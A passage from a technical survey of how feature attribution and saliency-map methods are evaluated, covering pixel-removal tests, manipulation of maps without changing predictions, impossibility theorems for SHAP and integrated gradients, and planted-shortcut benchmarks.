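Estimating removed pixels from their neighbours may even add to the bias. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so this method restores a single removed pixel almost perfectly but can't restore the middle of a large removed region.

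Song and colleagues also prove that a map can score better while containing less information about the model. In their example, the label equals the first of two pixels and the second is irrelevant. A program that always ranks the first pixel higher gets a perfect ROAR score without using the model. Blurring a map can't add information about the model either, but that doesn't make the blurred map worse, because blurring can suppress noise and so improve the ranking. A better ROAR score alone doesn't show whether blurring has suppressed noise or only removed information about the model.

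### Whether deletion and insertion agree

Most papers still use deletion and insertion without retraining, and the two often disagree. The table shows ImageNet scores for seven methods, taken from *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021). XRAI is a version of integrated gradients that rates whole regions. The last column is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

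| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 | 0.456 |
| XRAI | 0.40 | 0.086 | 0.314 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.033 | 0.307 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.051 | 0.289 |
| LRP (epsilon rule) | 0.28 | 0.014 | 0.266 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.28 | 0.014 | 0.266 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.029 | 0.241 |

The two methods with the best insertion scores rank fifth and last on deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) gives a likely reason. Its method divides the image into a grid, and finer grids improved deletion scores but worsened insertion scores. Removing a few scattered pixels can be enough to spoil a complete image, but a network needs connected regions to recognise something in a blank one. The paper argues for deletion because the altered images stay closer to the original.

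*READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video classifiers, points out that inserting the highest-ranked parts produces the same image as deleting the lowest-ranked ones, if both use the same filling for the missing parts. The disagreement between insertion and deletion is therefore the same one Rong and colleagues found between the two removal orders. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods on both tests also depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels.

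Deletion and insertion tests can agree when the gap between methods is large. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explained predictions of how many more cycles a jet engine will run, based on sensor readings instead of images. Removing the 20% of readings ranked highest by either integrated gradients or occlusion changed the prediction by about 35 cycles, while removing those ranked highest by a network's attention weights changed it by only 13. Attention also did much worse on insertion, though its weights came from a different network. Integrated gradients did slightly better than occlusion on deletion and slightly worse on insertion.

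Several papers from 2026, including *Learn to Rank*, subtract one score from the other and call the result "faithfulness". This hides the disagreement between the two scores. In the table above, the difference ranks the methods in the same order as insertion, apart from breaking a tie, because the insertion scores span 0.23 and the deletion scores only 0.07. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) instead uses ROAD in both removal orders, which at least lets a reader see whether the two orders give conflicting results.

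*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) searches directly for the pixel ranking with the best insertion and deletion scores, so a high score mainly confirms that the search worked. Testing whether the ranking is also faithful would require filling in the missing pixels in a way the search did not use.

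## Changing the map while the prediction stays the same

Besides removing pixels, researchers have tested maps by trying to change them while keeping the prediction fixed. If the highlighted area of a scan can move while the picture and the diagnosis stay practically the same, a doctor can't safely use the map to decide where to take a biopsy.

### Adding a constant to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, start from a change that makes no difference to the predictions. They add the same image m to every input and cancel it inside the network. A first-layer neuron that computes w·x + b gets the new bias b − w·m, so that

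w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

The second network therefore gives each shifted image the same score that the first network gives the original, and the gradients are also equal. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the maps should be equal too, a requirement they call input invariance.

The test used two networks, each with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs, that classify MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy. The first receives pixel values from 0 to 1. The second receives the same values shifted by m = −1, so they range from −1 to 0. Gradient and guided backpropagation maps were the same for both networks, while gradient times input and LRP maps differed. Integrated gradients maps differed with a baseline of zero but were the same when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data. SmoothGrad maps were the same only when the method it averaged gave the same map for both networks.

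The failures arise because zero means black in the first network and white in the second. Suppose a model predicts 10 ice cream sales for each degree Celsius. At 20 °C, gradient times input attributes 200 sales to the temperature. If the input is in kelvin, the same model computes 10 × (T − 273.15), and the attribution becomes 2,931.5 sales, although the prediction is still 200.

Using the darkest pixel value as the baseline works only if the shift m is the same at every pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues used a checkerboard as the shift, it appeared in the integrated gradients maps with either baseline. They also calculated a shift from a hand-drawn cat, and the cat appeared in the map meant to explain the network's prediction for a digit.

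These results show a problem with the baseline more than with integrated gradients. If the user also moves the baseline from x′ to x′ + m, every point on the path moves by m and the attributions stay the same. A user should check what a value of zero represents after preprocessing. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour, so a baseline of zero is that colour, not black.

### Image changes too small to see

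Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and searched for changes to the image that a person can't see and that alter the map as much as possible while preserving the predicted label. They tested the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on the SqueezeNet network, using 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs.

Even random noise changed which pixels ranked highest. Moving every pixel value up or down by 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, left on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels in the top 1,000. This measure exaggerates the change, because a highlight that moves by one pixel counts as lost. The overall shape of the maps stayed much the same.

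Deliberate searches for perturbations changed the maps far more. One version lowered the ranks of the highest-scoring pixels, another shifted the map's centre of mass, and a third moved the highlights to a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the highlights moved to a cloud above the truck while the predicted label stayed the same. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, but it was still vulnerable.

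Ghorbani and colleagues explain this with second derivatives. If H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives, a small change δ to the image changes the gradient by approximately

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

In a linear model H is zero, so the gradient map can't change. In a nonlinear model, the number of inputs matters because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a unit's weights on the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image all have the same magnitude, and their squares add up to 1. Moving each value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the unit's weighted sum by about 3.9. This fits the finding that the much smaller CIFAR-10 images were harder to manipulate.

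The formula in the paper's main example covers a single unit, where every attribution changes by the same factor and the pixels keep the same ranking. Changing that ranking requires several units that respond to different parts of the image.

### Steering a map towards a chosen picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target. If h is the attribution map, t the target map and g the network's vector of outputs, they looked for an altered image z that minimises

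‖h(z) − t‖² + γ × ‖g(z) − g(x)‖²

The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the outputs close to those for the original image x. γ sets the balance between them.

The experiment used a VGG-16 network and 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six methods, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. The target map usually came from another photograph, so a picture of a dog could receive the map of a cat. The new maps closely resembled their targets, every predicted label stayed the same, and the median change in the output vector was about 0.001. In one case the map displayed a sentence saying that it had been manipulated. Three other types of network gave similar results.

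### The curvature explanation

Images with the same score form a surface, just as points at the same height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so if the surface is flat, the gradient points in the same direction everywhere on it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction but not the score.

Dombrowski and colleagues make this precise for networks that use softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU:

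softplus(x) = (1/β) × ln(1 + exp(βx))

A larger β makes the bend sharper and brings the function closer to a ReLU. If n(p) is the gradient at image p, scaled to length 1, then for two nearby images p and q on the surface

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ × d(p, q) ≤ β × C × d(p, q)

Here λ is the largest curvature in the area, d(p, q) is the distance along the surface, and C depends on the weights. Two nearly identical images can be far apart along the surface, even though the straight line between them is short. The bound grows without limit as β grows, because the surfaces of a ReLU network consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks. The theorem covers only the gradient, and the evidence for the other five methods is experimental.

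The function max(x₁, x₂) shows the effect of a single kink. Its score is 1.001 at both (1.001, 1) and (1, 1.001), which are almost the same input.

| Method | Attributions at (1.001, 1) | Attributions at (1, 1.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | (1.001, 0) | (0, 1.001) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | (0.503, 0.497) | (0.497, 0.503) |
| Gradient with softplus, β = 1 | (0.500, 0.500) | (0.500, 0.500) |
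| Shapley values, baseline of zero | (0.501, 0.500) | (0.500, 0.501) |

The first two methods transfer all the credit from one feature to the other, while the last three barely react.

### Smoothing only the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues therefore propose replacing the ReLUs with softplus units, with β around 1, when computing the map, while keeping the ReLUs for prediction. This replacement recovered the original maps from manipulated images for all six methods, and SmoothGrad had the same effect. When they aimed the manipulation at the smoothed methods themselves, the maps were further from the target map than without smoothing.

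For a network with one layer, the softplus gradient provably equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies of the input and a particular bell-shaped noise distribution. In deeper networks, the two maps only look similar. The softplus version needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

However, replacing ReLU with softplus means that the map describes a modified network. At an input of 0, a ReLU outputs 0, but softplus with a β of 1 outputs 0.69, and such differences can build up over many layers. Dombrowski and colleagues also noticed that as β falls, gradient maps come to resemble those of LRP and guided backpropagation. Both methods did poorly in the weight randomization test, so some of the added stability may arise because the maps reflect the input image rather than the network.

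### A term that softmax cancels

The map can also change while the image stays the same. A classifier first computes a raw score fᵢ for each class i, and the softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out what happens if someone adds the same function g of the input to every raw score:

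exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

∇(fᵢ + g) = ∇fᵢ + ∇g

The first line holds because exp(g) cancels from the numerator and denominator. The probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of each raw score changes by ∇g, which can be any vector. For example, let the raw score be 2x₁ for "cat" and 0 for "dog", and add 100x₂ to both. The probabilities still depend only on x₁, but the gradient for "cat" changes from (2, 0) to (2, 100).

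*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that altering a VGG19 network can change its heatmaps without changing its predictions. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the pre-softmax scores highlighted the upper left corner for every class, while those from the softmax probabilities stayed the same.

This matters even if nobody tampers with the network, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and so does not determine g. To explain why gradient maps nevertheless look sensible, Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a raw score also acts as an implicit model of what images of its class look like, and that its gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class.

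To test this, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, with a penalty that improves the implicit model. The maps became less noisy, but accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. With a simpler penalty on the size of the gradient, the maps also improved, and accuracy fell only to 76.60%.

Srinivas and Fleuret then used the gradients of these two networks to choose which pixels to remove from the inputs of the original network. These gradients identified unimportant pixels better than the original network's own gradients did. They count this as support for their hypothesis. The result is also a reason for caution about removal tests, since a map can apparently score well by marking what is typical of a class without describing the network being tested.

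Some researchers advise against using gradients of raw scores, but gradients of probabilities become very small when the probability is close to 0 or 1, because the curve is nearly flat there. With two classes and a probability of 0.999, the gradient of the probability is only about a thousandth of the gradient of the difference between the raw scores. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient and integration methods located the relevant region better when they explained raw scores.

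Explaining the difference between two raw scores avoids both problems, because the term g cancels and softmax can't flatten the result. In the example, the gradient of "cat" minus "dog" is (2, 0) before and after the change. However, the user has to choose which class to compare with.

### Training for stable maps

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, change the training itself. For each training image x, they look for a nearby image z that produces large attributions when integrated gradients runs from x to z. Here the method explains the change in the training loss. They then minimise

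loss(x) + λ × max Σᵢ |IGᵢ(x, z)|

where the maximum is over all images z within a small distance of x, and λ sets the weight of the stability term. By completeness, the attributions add up to the change in the loss. Ordinary adversarial training limits that change, but large positive and negative attributions can still cancel. Taking absolute values prevents this.

The table shows the results on two datasets. Overlap is the share of the highest-ranked pixels (1,000 for the flowers and 100 for Fashion-MNIST) that stayed in that group after a search like the one Ghorbani and colleagues used. All figures are percentages.

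| Training | Flowers, accuracy | Flowers, overlap | Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | Fashion-MNIST, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.76 | 8.12 | 90.86 | 39.01 |
| Adversarial | 83.82 | 55.87 | 85.73 | 46.12 |
| Stability term | 85.29 | 64.68 | 85.13 | 59.22 |
| Stability term and adversarial | 82.35 | 66.33 | 85.44 | 72.08 |

On the flower images, adversarial training alone achieved about four fifths of the largest gain. The stability term alone produced a larger gain than that and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. On Fashion-MNIST, every version lowered accuracy by more than five points, but the stability term increased the overlap much more than adversarial training did.

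The optimisation only partly worked. On MNIST, the ordinary loss ended near 1 while the stability term stayed between 10 and 20, and training became very unstable in deeper networks. Chen and colleagues measured stability only with integrated gradients, the method they had trained for, so the gains may not carry over to maps made with other methods.

### Whether the method or the model is fragile

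Ghorbani and colleagues do not think their results show that attribution methods are broken. The gradient correctly measures the network's response to tiny changes at both the original and the altered image, so if the two maps differ, the network's response differs too. Chen and colleagues similarly describe attributions as facts about the model, so they try to repair the model.

This defence is right about the gradient, but it doesn't justify the way people usually read a map. In the max(x₁, x₂) example, the gradient is correct at both points, but a user would be wrong to conclude that only x₁ matters at (1.001, 1), because x₂ would keep the score at 1 if x₁ disappeared. Shapley values for the same function hardly change between the two points, so the instability comes from measuring the effect of tiny changes close to a kink. Dombrowski and colleagues' finding that smoothing restores the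 original map is consistent with this. It suggests that their manipulation changed the fine slopes of the score but left its response to larger changes mostly intact.

A map should change if the model's behaviour does. Sarpong and Commey list a common definition of stability, which requires a constant L such that

‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ ≤ L × ‖x₁ − x₂‖

for any two inputs x₁ and x₂, where φ is the attribution. No finite L works for the gradient of the maximum function, because the gradient jumps however close the two inputs are. But the definition ignores the model's output. If a small change to an image halves the model's confidence, a map that stays the same may be the worse one. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, criticise existing tests for largely ignoring such differences in output. They propose a new definition of similar inputs and use a generative network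 to produce them, so that the test reveals weaknesses of the attribution method and not of the neural network.

### Different maps from equally accurate models

Retraining a model can also change its maps without affecting its accuracy much. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a network that detects lung conditions in chest X-rays. They trained one version to keep its Grad-CAM highlights inside the area radiologists had marked, and another to keep them outside it. The table shows the results for two conditions. AUC measures how well the network separates patients with the condition from those without it (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), and the hit rate measures how often the map points to the marked area.

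| Network | Atelectasis, AUC | Atelectasis, hit rate | Enlarged cardiomediastinum, AUC | Enlarged cardiomediastinum, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Trained to highlight inside | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Trained to highlight outside | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

A hospital that chose between these networks by AUC alone would not notice the difference. The figures don't show whether the networks relied on different parts of the X-ray or only produced different maps. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such tests evaluate a model and an explanation method together. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that people can also build models that look harmless when explained with LIME and SHAP.

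*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a medical image classifier can shift its maps to other regions without changing its performance. The paper argues that testing a single attribution method is not enough to call a model's explanations stable in general. For example, the maximum function has an unstable gradient but stable Shapley values.

Attributions can also vary with the examples that happen to be in the data. *RoSHAP* (2026) repeats the analysis on resampled data and treats each feature's SHAP value as a distribution instead of a single number. It then gives the highest ranks to features whose values are consistently present, large and stable. This takes much more computation than a single explanation. One experiment used 50 such runs of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. The method does not yet cover randomness in the model itself,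 such as different starting weights.

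## The impossibility theorems: what an attribution cannot establish

Suppose a loan applicant learns that her income contributed 0.5 to her score and wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise the score further. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; revised version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that for a rich class of models, nobody can guarantee that integrated gradients or SHAP will answer this question better than guessing. The result holds even if the software computes the attributions exactly, so using more steps or samples doesn't help.

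### Different models with the same attribution

An example with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 shows the core of the proof. Model A returns 0.5x. Model B returns 2x up to x = 0.5 and 1.5 − x after that. Both models return 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the input, so any method that satisfies completeness must attribute 0.5 to x in both. Integrated gradients does this because model B's gradient is 2 over the first half of the path and −1 over the second half, which averages to 0.5.

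But if x rises from 1 to 1.1, model A's score rises to 0.55 and model B's falls to 0.4. A user who sees only the attribution can't tell whether the score will rise or fall. Model B is also easy to build, since 2 × ReLU(x) − 3 × ReLU(x − 0.5) gives the same values for any x above zero.

Averaging over many baselines, as SHAP usually does, doesn't solve the problem. With baselines spread evenly between 0 and 1, the attribution of x is the score at the input minus the average score. This separates A from B, but a third model, C, gets the same attribution as A, and C's score still falls at the input.

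| Model | Attribution, baseline of 0 | Attribution, baselines from 0 to 1 | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.5x | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B: 2x, then 1.5 − x | 0.5 | −0.125 | −1 |
| C: 5x − 1.5, then 1.5 − x | 2 | 0.25 | −1 |

Reporting both attributions would distinguish these three models. However, a model's output can always be given another bend far from the input without changing either number. For example, a model that falls from 0 to −1 at x = 0.25, climbs to 1 at x = 0.5 and then follows 1.5 − x matches model A on both.

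The same construction works with many features. If a model sums a separate function of each feature, integrated gradients and SHAP attribute to each feature the change in its function from the baseline. We can therefore replace 0.5x with model B in such a model without changing any attribution.

### Guessing as the yardstick

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The two hypotheses might be that raising the feature raises the score and that raising it lowers the score, and the user picks one after seeing the attribution. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "raises" when that is true, and specificity is the probability of answering "lowers" when that is true. Because the user doesn't know which model she has, each is defined as the lowest such probability across all models that fit the hypothesis in question.

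Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "raises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Guessing can reach any pair of values that add up to 1. For complete and linear methods, the theorem states that no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee more:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Models A and B have the same attribution, so any rule based on the attribution must return "raises" with the same probability p for both. The rule is then right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p.

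The proof requires a rich class of models, in which a model's behaviour near the input places no limit on its behaviour further away. ReLU networks can meet this condition because they can have kinks wherever the proof requires them. Linear models do not meet it, and for them an attribution of 0.5 means that the slope is 0.5. Knowing that the score never changes direction as a feature increases would also be enough to infer the direction of the feature's effect. A lender who builds a model whose score can't fall as income rises can safely tell an applicant that more income won't lower the score.

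The proof also works only if the baseline is outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. With a baseline of 0.9, the attribution of x would be 0.05 in model A and −0.1 in model B, and both signs would be correct. Baselines such as a black image or an average customer are usually much further away than that.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result, in which the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. To see how such a figure can arise, suppose the score's changes from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 are independent random numbers from the same distribution, equally likely to be positive or negative. The attribution is their sum. Its sign is wrong for the half near the input if the two changes have opposite signs and the more distant one is larger in magnitude, which happens in a quarter of cases. As the neighbourhood around the input shrinks, the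 change outside it usually dominates, and the share approaches one half. Trained networks need not behave like these random functions, so a quarter is not an estimate of the error rate in practice.

### Why the gradient succeeds here

The plain gradient failed on the flat part of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), but it gives the right answer for all three models in the table: 0.5 for model A and −1 for models B and C. If the user asks about a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient is the answer. It doesn't satisfy completeness, so it doesn't have to account for what happens between the baseline and the input.

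This advantage disappears as the neighbourhood grows. If model A's slope changed to −1 at x = 1.01, its gradient at the input would still be 0.5, but raising x to 1.1 would lower the score by 0.085. A user planning a change to the input therefore needs to know how the model behaves over the whole range of that change.

### Recourse and spurious features in trained networks

The theorem concerns models that could exist, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained ones. They used eight datasets, some tabular and some of images, and retrained each network ten times. They tested the methods on 20 examples, changing a feature by up to 10% of its range.

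The experiments covered two tasks. In the recourse task, the user wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better score, as a rejected loan applicant would. In the spurious-feature task, the user wants to know whether the score responds to a feature at all. An engineer might ask this about the photographer's tag in the horse photographs.

Turning an attribution into an answer requires a threshold. For example, a feature might count as irrelevant if its attribution is below 0.1. The team tried 40 thresholds and plotted the results as ROC curves, which show how many true cases a test catches against how many false alarms it raises. A useful method's curve lies well above the diagonal line that guessing produces.

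The results differed between tabular data and images, so success on one is poor evidence that a method will work on the other. The paper shows only the curves, without a summary number for each method, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. The test also uses attributions measured from a distant baseline to predict the effect of a step of only 10%, and the theorem offers no guarantee in that situation.

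### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define what they want to know and then test it by running the model. For the loan applicant this could work as follows:

1. Choose the largest change in income that is realistic.
2. Draw random incomes within that range, above and below her real one, and keep her other data fixed.
3. Run the model on each version.
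4. Compare the average score for the higher incomes with the average for the lower ones.

For models A and B, one extra run at x = 1.1 is enough. More complicated functions need more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a bound on the number and give an example with 20,000. A standard inequality for averages gives a similar figure. If scores lie between 0 and 1, about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate an average to within 0.01 with 95% probability, and about 185 are enough to estimate it to within 0.1. These numbers are not excessive, since KernelSHAP can take 200,000 runs to explain one prediction.

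Querying the model directly is clearly better when the user has a specific question, but it helps less when the user doesn't know what to ask. Someone who hadn't noticed the photographer's tag wouldn't have thought to test it, and an image has too many possible regions to test them all. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the map to find the tag, then edited photographs to confirm its effect. The theorem gives no reason to object to this approach.

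### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about the worst case across every model in the class, including many that no training run would produce. It therefore rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that integrated gradients or SHAP will usually mislead people about the models they use. Someone who wants to rely on these methods for recourse would need separate evidence that the model is well behaved between the baseline and the input.

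It also covers only questions about behaviour near the input. If we ask how much x adds to the score compared with a baseline of 0, the answer of 0.5 is correct for both A and B, because setting x to 0 lowers either score by 0.5. With several features, the methods still divide the difference from the baseline according to their axioms. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that an attribution is meaningful only relative to its assumptions, such as the choice of baseline.

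Later papers sometimes misdescribe the result. Sarpong and Commey present it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and a 2026 preprint on feature rankings claims that no method can have both completeness and linearity, although integrated gradients has both. The theorem is about what a user can infer from a method with these properties.

The proof for SHAP does not cover the conditional version of SHAP, which Bilodeau and colleagues leave to future work. But the two versions are identical when there is only one feature, so models A and C are a counterexample for both if the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

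Some researchers have responded by designing methods that fall outside the theorem. *Prospector Heads* (2024) drops completeness, so its token scores need not add up to the model's prediction. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), Arora, Acharya and colleagues train a ranking of a language model's internal components to minimise a loss that the user chooses. They argue that the theorem doesn't apply because their method produces only an ordering, which stays the same if we add a constant to every score, and because it optimises the user's task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues had called for.

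The argument from optimisation is much stronger, because optimising for a task adds information about the model, though only about that task. Adding 1 to every integrated-gradients attribution would break completeness, but a user would learn nothing new from the result. Nor would a user learn anything new if the values were discarded and only their order kept, because the theorem covers every rule for reading the attributions, including rules that use only the order. Escaping the theorem removes one reason to doubt a method, but its designers still have to show that it works.

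### Why prior knowledge of the model matters

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to the gradient in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with a class of functions that the model could belong to and keep those that match its prediction at one input. They then keep only the functions that also match the explanation. The explanation counts as informative if this second step makes the class less complex, as measured by how well its functions can fit random labels of +1 and −1 at a set of sample points.

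For linear functions, the gradient is highly informative because the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole function. But if the class includes functions with tiny, steep ripples around a straight line, the gradient at one point may reflect only a ripple. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is uninformative for such a class and for the class of all bounded differentiable functions. To prove this, they take the function that best fits the random labels and bend it in a tiny region around the input until its gradient matches the explanation. The bend avoids the sample points, so the function fits the labels as well as before.

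Similar results hold for SHAP on decision trees. SHAP is uninformative if the trees can be any size but becomes informative if they are shallow. Limits on the function's slope and curvature likewise make the gradient informative. For example, if a developer can vouch that the slope changes by at most 1 per unit of x, a slope of 0.5 at the input guarantees that the score keeps rising for the next half unit.

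Günther and colleagues conclude that without such assurances, current explanations are meaningless for auditing, and they doubt that these methods could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, on the right to an explanation. This conclusion goes further than their definition allows. SHAP values add up to the score minus the model's average score, so together with the prediction they reveal that average. Under the definition, SHAP values for large trees are still uninformative, although an applicant might well want to know how her score compares with the average. A gradient that is uninformative under the definition still gives the correct slope at the input. The proofs do show that neither kind of explanation can support conclusions about the rest of the function unless the user knows something else about the model.

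### Recourse, robustness and unrelated features

Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that no single attribution method can always be both robust and sensitive to recourse. A method is robust if small changes to the input don't cause large changes in the attribution, and sensitive to recourse if the attribution points to a change that achieves what the user wants. The paper gives counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

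Suppose the score is the absolute value of x, and a user who needs a score of 1 can change x by at most 1. At x = 0.1 she has to raise x, and at x = −0.1 she has to lower it. An attribution that gives the right direction must be positive when x is above zero and negative when x is below zero. If it also varies continuously with x, it is zero at x = 0 and gives her no direction there, although either would work. Fokkema and colleagues suggest letting a method return several attributions, which here would include both directions.

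Attributions can also mislead people about the data, even when the model is linear and the calculation is exact. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that gradients, LRP, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all assign importance to suppressor variables. Suppressor variables, like the 12 unrelated features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial dataset, have no statistical link to the quantity the model predicts but help the model cancel noise in other features.

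For example, suppose one sensor measures a signal plus noise and another measures only the noise. A model can recover the signal by subtracting the second reading from the first. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns 3 to the first sensor and −2 to the second. These attributions are right about the model, which uses both sensors. But a doctor who took the second attribution as a sign that the second sensor's reading is related to a disease would be wrong.

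### Rankings of correlated features

In a May 2026 preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads claim another impossibility, for rankings of features across retrained models. They consider global importance, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset. They want a ranking to be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that attributions add up to the score.

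The four-line proof assumes that for any two correlated features in a group, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, some model in the class relies more on one and another model relies more on the other. A complete ranking must put one of the features first. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for every model, so it is wrong for one of these two models.

The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption, and the theorem does not show how often such reversals happen. Caraker and colleagues argue that the reversals are inevitable when the data and the training procedure treat the two features symmetrically. They admit that one step of this argument is informal, and real features are rarely exact substitutes. As evidence that the problem is common, they report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

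Some of their quantitative claims fit their own data poorly. For boosted decision trees, they derive that the favoured of two correlated features should receive 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 this predicts a ratio of 5.26, but the ratios they measured from how often the trees used each feature ranged from 1.30 to 2.49, depending on tree depth. They add a correction factor for shallow trees and describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. They also checked 305 theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but Lean confirms only that the conclusions follow from the axioms, which for this formula include assumptions about how trees choose features. The main results therefore still need independent confirmation.

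Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when two features can't be separated. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter for a prediction problem in general, but it is less suitable for a rejected loan applicant, because only one of those models made the decision and the average may not describe it.

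## Planted shortcuts and human users

Researchers test attribution maps against a known answer by planting a feature in the training data that predicts the label. They confirm that the trained network relies on the feature, then check whether the maps highlight it. If the feature has no real connection to the task, like a hospital's tag on an X-ray, they call it a shortcut or a spurious feature.

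Expert outlines are a poor substitute for a planted feature. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared attribution maps with the areas radiologists marked on chest X-rays and found low agreement. Baniecki and colleagues reply that the low agreement may be due to a fault in the network rather than in the maps.

### Making a network depend on a known feature

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. They placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then correctly classified 97% of backgrounds that contained no animal.

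They used SSIM to compare 15 kinds of map with a mask that gives all the credit to the background. Thirteen scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the winners of the original retraining tests, scored only 0.06 and 0.08. In a second comparison, all 15 scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad came first with 0.98. This comparison weighted the mask by each method's own map of the background without the animal, so a method could do well just because its map hardly changed when the animal was added.

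Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object to the mask. They found that a network trained on the same data was also accurate when given only the animals. The background was enough for correct answers, but this doesn't show the network ignored the animals. They raise a similar objection to an earlier benchmark by Yang (2019), *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, in which some methods credited the wrong features more often than others.

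Their own procedure removes the alternative:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and give each photograph a random label.
2. Alter part of every photograph with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region.
3. Train a network, and keep it only if its accuracy on new photographs exceeds 95%.
4. Compute the share of the map's total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls inside the altered region.

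Because the labels are random, a network that ignores the alteration would get only half of them right on average. A network with 95% accuracy must be using the alteration, so the share should be close to 100%.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration and tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on the 70 that were accurate enough. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in the altered regions, which covered an average of 40% of the image. A random map would score 40%. The result depended strongly on the kind of alteration.

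The measure can give a low score to a small region even when it stands out clearly on the map. If the region covers 5% of the image and each pixel outside gets a tenth of the attribution of a pixel inside, the region's share of the total is only about 34%. By the same calculation, SHAP's 69% corresponds to a map where pixels outside the region get about 30% as much attribution as those inside.

Some attribution outside the shortcut's region may be correct. A network can recognise that part of a photograph is too bright by comparing it with the rest of the image. The rest then acts as a suppressor variable, which helps the prediction although it is unrelated to the label. This argument is weaker for a watermark, which a network can recognise without using the rest of the image.

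The maps often marked a watermark when one was present, but they were worse at showing that the network had predicted the negative label because there was none. LIME, for example, can hide a watermark and measure how the output changes, but it can't add one. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution as correct if it falls where a watermark could have been.

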